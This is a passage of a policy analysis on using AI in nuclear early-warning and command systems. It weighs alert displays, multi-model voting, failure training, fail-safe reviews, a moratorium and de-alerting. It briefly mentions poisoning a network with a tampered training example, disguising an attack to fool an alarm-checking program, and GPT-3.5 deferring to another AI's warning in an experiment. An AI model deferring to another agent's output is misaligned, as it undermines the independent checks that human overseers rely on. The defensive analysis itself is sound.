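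The European Leadership Network studied bias in a setting closer to a nuclear crisis, but with a weaker method. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers played through a simulated crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruptions, and the third also included automated warnings about possible bias.

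Participants identified seven biases as especially relevant to nuclear crises, including worst-case thinking, overconfidence, assuming bad faith by the enemy, and believing that leaders can control escalation precisely. Participants tended to trust the AI when it supported their existing views and dismiss it when it didn't. Pogrebna and Paul also report that confident speakers often influenced decisions more than the data did. If the same happened on a missile-warning call, a commander's tone of voice might influence the decision more than whether the assessment was "medium" or "high".

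The workshop can't show how common or strong these biases are. All the groups played the same scenario in the same order, so they may have changed their behavior in later rounds because they had learned what to expect. Participants also knew the subject was bias, which would have encouraged them to look for it.

### Retaliating on warning or on proof

Defense Secretary Brown assured Carter in 1980 that there was no chance of "irretrievable actions" based on ambiguous computer information, according to a memo quoted by Time. That assurance depends on somebody recognizing that the information is ambiguous. A forged attack might look convincing, and software might give it a high score.

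Falcone and colleagues argue that the United States should retaliate only when it has proof of an attack, such as further sensor data or confirmation that a weapon has landed. They support "decide under attack", a policy proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former head of NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning turned out to be false. The order would remain in force if the president died or lost contact with the military. The president could also limit the order to some forces, for example preparing submarines and land-based missiles while keeping the bombers on the ground.

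Falcone and colleagues base their case partly on how many weapons would survive a first strike. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survived. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian attack than before it. Fewer targets would be worth hitting because many Russian silos would already be empty.

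If this is right, waiting would do much less harm than planners feared in the 1970s. If surviving forces reduce L2 to a tenth of its value in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 90 to about 99 percent.

The argument against waiting is stronger for command posts than for missiles, because surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. Hart and Goldwater expected that, after a submarine attack on the command posts, the country would depend on whatever survived, mainly aircraft that had taken off in time. So they saw great value in using the few minutes before the first impact, though they were describing the network of 1980. An enemy who expected the president to wait might also concentrate on killing leaders and cutting communications.

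A delayed order is meant to solve this problem, because the president could give it before losing contact. But if the strike goes ahead by default, there is a different risk that an order to cancel it might not get through. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might fake a convincing attack across several systems, wait for the president to order the strike, and then disrupt communications to block the cancellation. They reply that other means of communication would probably still work, since no warheads would have landed.

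Requiring proof of an attack before the strike could go ahead would protect better against a forged attack. But after a real attack, somebody would have to survive, confirm it and get that confirmation to the missile crews.

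## Proposed changes to displays, training and procedure

Requiring proof before a launch would make a mistaken warning less dangerous. Most other proposals are meant to make mistakes rarer or easier to notice. They would change what crews see and how they train, how engineers build the software, and what rules governments set. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of them in a realistic nuclear alert, so the case for them rests on past false alarms, experiments with other tasks, and calculation.

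### Two versions of an alert screen

A more informative display would show each sensor's report beside the combined result, mark missing and conflicting data, and give the measurement before its interpretation. In the invented example on a quiet day, both sensors have reported, and engineers think it equally likely that the sensors' errors are independent and that they may share a cause. Suppose also that a second radar is down for repairs.

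A single-score screen might show a map with a track heading for North America and the words "Missile attack: 16 percent". The other version would keep the map and the score but add these lines:

| Line | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| Satellite | Moving heat source, first detected 11 minutes ago. Software's interpretation: missile |
| Radar 1 | Object on a path toward North America, first detected 1 minute ago. Software's interpretation: missile |
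| Radar 2 | No data. Scheduled repairs since yesterday. No effect on the estimate |
| Conflicts | None between the working sensors |
| Main doubt | 90 percent if the sensors' errors are independent, 9 percent if they may share a fault |
| Starting assumption | Quiet day, 1 in 100,000. In a crisis, at 1 in 1,000, the estimate would be 95 percent |
| Next check | Call Radar 1 and ask whether its own screen shows the object |

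The line for Radar 2 stops an officer from reading an empty display as an all-clear. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same mistake among people who use AI to review the safety of civil nuclear plants. They may treat the absence of an alert as evidence of safety, even if it reflects only the limits of what the software can detect. The line on the starting assumption matters as much as the main doubt, because if an adviser knew that a crisis had begun, the estimate would rise to 95 percent, slightly higher than if an engineer ruled out a shared fault.

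Reading the extra lines might take half a minute of the roughly three minutes a crew has on Blair's timeline. The lines could also do harm. In some experiments, people who were shown uncertainty were more likely to call something a threat, and a leader who plans for the worst may remember only the 90 percent. Official standards are another obstacle, because US doctrine, as Shanahan quotes it, requires warning to be "unambiguous", and this screen is openly ambiguous.

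A president will probably hear the assessment by telephone, so the crew would also need a spoken version that keeps the main doubt, such as "16 percent, but the satellite and radar may share a fault". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) sets a minimum for human control that is relevant to this call. Leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The mock screen doesn't show which lines came from AI, so it would need another label to meet the first condition.

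The president now has the Black Book, a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology imagines replacing it in small steps. A tablet could first display the same pages, then link to databases, then offer information the president hadn't thought to request, and finally recommend a course of action. Long finds each step potentially reasonable but thinks each probably adds risk, because researchers are only beginning to understand how advanced AI affects human judgement.

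### Keeping AI out of one channel

Dual phenomenology protects against false alarms only if the satellite and radar channels don't fail in the same way. Two neural networks trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistake, even if one processes heat data and the other processes radar echoes. One remedy is to allow machine learning in only one channel and require the other to use fixed rules that engineers can inspect.

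Two existing proposals come close to recommending a radar channel without AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) grew out of three years of talks among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It recommends a second source of input for comparison wherever probabilistic AI helps to detect threats, and physical separation between launch command and the systems for warning and decision support. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, also calls for independent sources for checking AI, and for a warning system that still works if the AI fails. Such a channel would provide an independent check and still work if the AI failed, although neither proposal specifies one.

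Even a small overlap in errors would make the radar's confirmation much weaker evidence of an attack. In the invented example, the probability of an attack after both reports is 90 percent if the radar falsely confirms one in 1,000 false satellite alarms. If it confirms one in 100, the probability falls to 48 percent. Engineers are unlikely to have enough serious false alarms on record to rule out the higher rate.

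The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also support the idea, because officers exposed them by checking sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computers. China may be weakening this kind of check. The Jamestown Foundation warns that the Chinese army's emphasis on speed and its attempts to fuse data from several sensors compromise dual phenomenology.

The channel without AI would miss any improvement AI brings, such as fewer false tracks or better detection of faint targets. It is also hard to separate AI from other software. Warning radars have used automated processing from the start, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. A usable rule would have to specify which software it excludes, such as any program whose rules engineers cannot read.

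### Several models instead of one

Another proposal is to run several models and act on their vote. Shaw, Williams and colleagues call this a "multi-model rule" in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts. They expect it to reduce false warnings that come from one model's biases or fabrications. Higgins and the Future of Life Institute both suggest training the models on different data.

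The models must not read each other's output, or their agreement may mean nothing, as when GPT-3.5 followed another AI's warning in Burga's experiment.

Suppose each of three models raises a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000 and misses one attack in 100. The table shows how the result depends on the voting rule and on whether the models share errors.

| | One model | Two of three must agree | All three must agree |
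|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, independent errors | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| False alarms, if all three share a tenth of them | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Missed attacks, independent errors | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |

If three models make independent errors, a majority vote reduces both false alarms and missed attacks. Requiring all three to agree would triple the number of missed attacks compared with using a single model. If the models share even a tenth of their false alarms, most of the benefit of voting disappears, and requiring all three to agree prevents hardly any more false alarms than a majority vote.

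Some overlap between the models is likely because they would all have to learn about nuclear attacks from synthetic (computer-generated) data. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider standards for such data an important first step. Separate teams could build separate simulators, at greater cost, but they might still make the same assumptions about how an enemy would attack. A vote also hides information unless the display shows how the models split, and the outvoted model may be right.

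### Software that may only challenge an alarm

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposes an algorithm that would generate arguments that an apparent attack is not real. He thinks American warning systems already process data so well that AI would add little speed or accuracy, but that they do not help a decision-maker who fears starting a nuclear war by mistake. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the system reduces this person's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". The algorithm would learn from past false alerts and test each new alert against them.

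An algorithm that looks for false alarms addresses automation bias directly, since people inclined to follow a machine would at least get reasons for doubt from one. Sankaran's historical evidence is mixed, however. Petrov did dismiss a false alarm, but Sankaran's other example involves real Soviet activity. Leonard Perroots, an American general, chose not to raise readiness during a NATO exercise in 1983, when parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. His decision is a good argument for restraint, but there was no false alarm for an algorithm to detect.

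The main objection is that such a program could hide a real attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that AI is more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear crisis because there is so little data from past ones. The analyst Alice Saltini gives the example of a model that mistakes incoming missiles for a meteor. A program trained only on false alerts would be especially prone to this kind of error because it would have no examples of a real attack. An enemy who knew how the program worked might also try to make an attack resemble a past fault.

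The program, though meant only to encourage restraint, could also push a leader toward launching when it raised no objection. Suppose it objects to 99 percent of false alarms and mistakenly objects to 10 percent of real attacks, with errors independent of the sensors'. In the invented example, two independent reports put the probability of attack at 90 percent. An objection would lower that to 49 percent, and the absence of one would raise it to 99.9 percent. Both results depend on the 10 percent figure, which nobody can measure without real attacks.

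A safer version would have to name a cause that the crew could check, such as sunlight shining into a satellite's sensor or an old rocket body falling to Earth on the same path. If it found none, it could list the causes it had checked for, so that officers wouldn't treat the lack of an explanation as proof of an attack. It should also be unable to remove an alarm or delay the call to the president. These limits would reduce the risk of the system hiding a real attack, but a leader who wanted the alarm to be false might still accept a plausible explanation too quickly.

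### Training with deliberate failures

Crews might check software more carefully if they had seen it fail. The best evidence for this is Burga's experiment, in which people who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to follow its later call for a nuclear strike. Instructors could add wrong scores, missing sensors and false tracks to exercises without telling the crew which faults to expect.

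Burga's experiment is weak evidence for a training policy because participants faced the misleading warning straight after seeing the failure, so it can't show whether the effect would last through months of quiet shifts. Hawley's account of the Patriot missile system is also discouraging, because crews kept making similar errors in tests after learning to question the system. Crews would probably need repeated exercises, with new kinds of failure each time so that they didn't just learn to recognize the old ones.

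Failure training could also make officers distrust correct warnings. Officers who overestimate how often alarms are false might dismiss a real attack, just as they might if an enemy had flooded them with false alarms. Instructors could reduce this risk by including correct warnings in the training and telling crews how often the software fails in service. They could also teach a specific check for each failure, such as calling the radar site. A better experiment would test crews months after training with both correct and incorrect warnings, and count how often they accept incorrect warnings and reject correct ones.

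Probasco and colleagues recommend a wider program for military decision support. Operators would qualify through classroom study and practice in safe conditions, and those whose software supports lethal decisions could also take an exam. Commanders would frequently reassess whether the whole unit could use the system properly, because conditions change. Each unit would have an AI safety officer, who could also record failures and share them with developers and other users. Instructors could use these records as realistic examples. In the Federation of American Scientists report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment proposes extending the vetting of people who work with nuclear weapons, because there are public reports of people whose behavior changed after they used AI.

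Instructors would need to run exercises on equipment with no connection to the live warning system, because in November 1979 simulated attack data crossed from a test into NORAD's live system. A president would have the least practice and be the hardest to train, because presidents have little time for exercises.

### Safety reviews and test standards

A fail-safe review is a thorough, independent, periodic check of how well a country's nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The United States finished one in 2024, after Congress required the secretary of defense to set it up. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from APLN, a network of security specialists in Asia and the Pacific, reports that nongovernmental organizations have since discussed such reviews at workshops with partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain.

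AI makes older fail-safe reviews outdated. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams lists assumptions that may no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The European Leadership Network wants governments to repeat the reviews as the technology changes. Reviewers would check whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process.

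A review could find faults like the format of the 1980 test message, which made a failed component look like an attack. A review costs little compared with new satellites and doesn't require an agreement with an enemy. But governments keep the results secret, so outsiders can't judge how thorough a review was or whether anyone acted on it.

Test standards would give reviewers a benchmark for judging AI tools. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026 described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate would be weak evidence that a model can do a particular task. The federation proposes separate tests for each nuclear use, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation, gradual loss of accuracy and how well people and the software perform together. It also wants "firebreaks", rules requiring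 a new review, new tests and fresh approval before a tool bought for maintenance or image sorting can be used for decision support. Test standards would also fill the gap in the Defense Innovation Unit's request, which required confidence scores without saying how accurate they must be.

No standard can make up for the lack of examples of nuclear war. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, asked in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" Testers could certify that software recognizes missiles, handles a lost radar correctly and helps crews reject planted errors, but they couldn't certify its estimate of the probability of an attack.

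### A moratorium on opaque models

In a commentary for a 2023 meeting of Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty members, Saltini proposed that nuclear-armed states keep neural networks out of critical nuclear command systems, including early warning. Ideally all nine nuclear-armed states would join, but she would start with talks among the five that the treaty recognizes. The ban would last until the networks became much more explainable and reliable, or until states agreed on strict criteria for using them. She argues that nobody can check a network's reasoning during an alert, and that a single tampered example in its training data could compromise it.

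Her precedent is the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, which gave the government time to develop alternatives and led it to support a test ban treaty. The comparison has a weakness, because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion but not a neural network inside a warning center. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar point about verification, calling algorithms "invisible," unlike missiles.

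Governments have shown little interest in a moratorium. Even the UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025, which RSIS notes no nuclear-weapon state supported, doesn't call for one. It urges these states to publish policies on how they will keep command systems under human control. In July 2026, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. It didn't define "reckless", so governments could disagree about whether such a treaty covered a false-track filter.

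Opponents of a moratorium think abstention is the greater risk, because present systems make mistakes too. Many of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed expected AI to make warnings more reliable. Long accepts that AI could raise a false alarm but, without giving figures, calls this risk "likely modest" compared with that of the existing, partly automated assessment. If a network did cut false satellite alarms by 90 percent without missing more attacks, the probability that an alarm was real in the invented example would rise from 1 to 9 percent, a benefit that a moratorium would give up.

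Rivalry between states is another argument against a ban. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) cites competition with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as one reason to use AI to forecast geopolitical events, and Saltini expects states to resist a moratorium because they fear losing an advantage. This argument is weaker for missile warning, where one country's more accurate system doesn't make another's less accurate. The case for abstaining is strongest for a network that produces one probability of attack, because nobody can test it. It is weakest for a filter whose mistakes engineers can count, so a narrower ban could prohibit the network and allow the filter.

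### More time to decide

Nearly all of these safeguards take time, because someone has to read a screen, call a radar site or question a model's output. The Nobel assembly therefore called on states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launching on warning. An earlier assembly in Chicago had discussed the same aim and two-person rules, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Sankaran quotes Fred Iklé, a former Pentagon official, who thought only a fool would promise a "totally reliable and safe launch on warning posture".

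The European Leadership Network favors de-alerting, which means making forces take longer to prepare for a launch. It also recommends regular tests of hotlines and advance notice of missile launches and large exercises. Advance notice would help with false alarms that better sensors can't prevent, where satellites and radar both correctly detect a rocket that is harmless.

If AI software saves minutes, Higgins wants militaries to use them for deliberation. A speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slow human channels can themselves calm a crisis. The Future of Life Institute warns, however, that if both sides use AI to act faster, neither gains time, and both may have to leave more to the software.

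The case against delay is that a country may lose its means to retaliate, or the leaders who could order retaliation. This worry is greatest for countries with small or vulnerable forces. The Jamestown Foundation explains that China has sought faster reactions partly so that more of its weapons would survive a first strike. De-alerting could also be dangerous in a crisis if one side began to restore its forces to readiness and the other thought it was preparing to attack.
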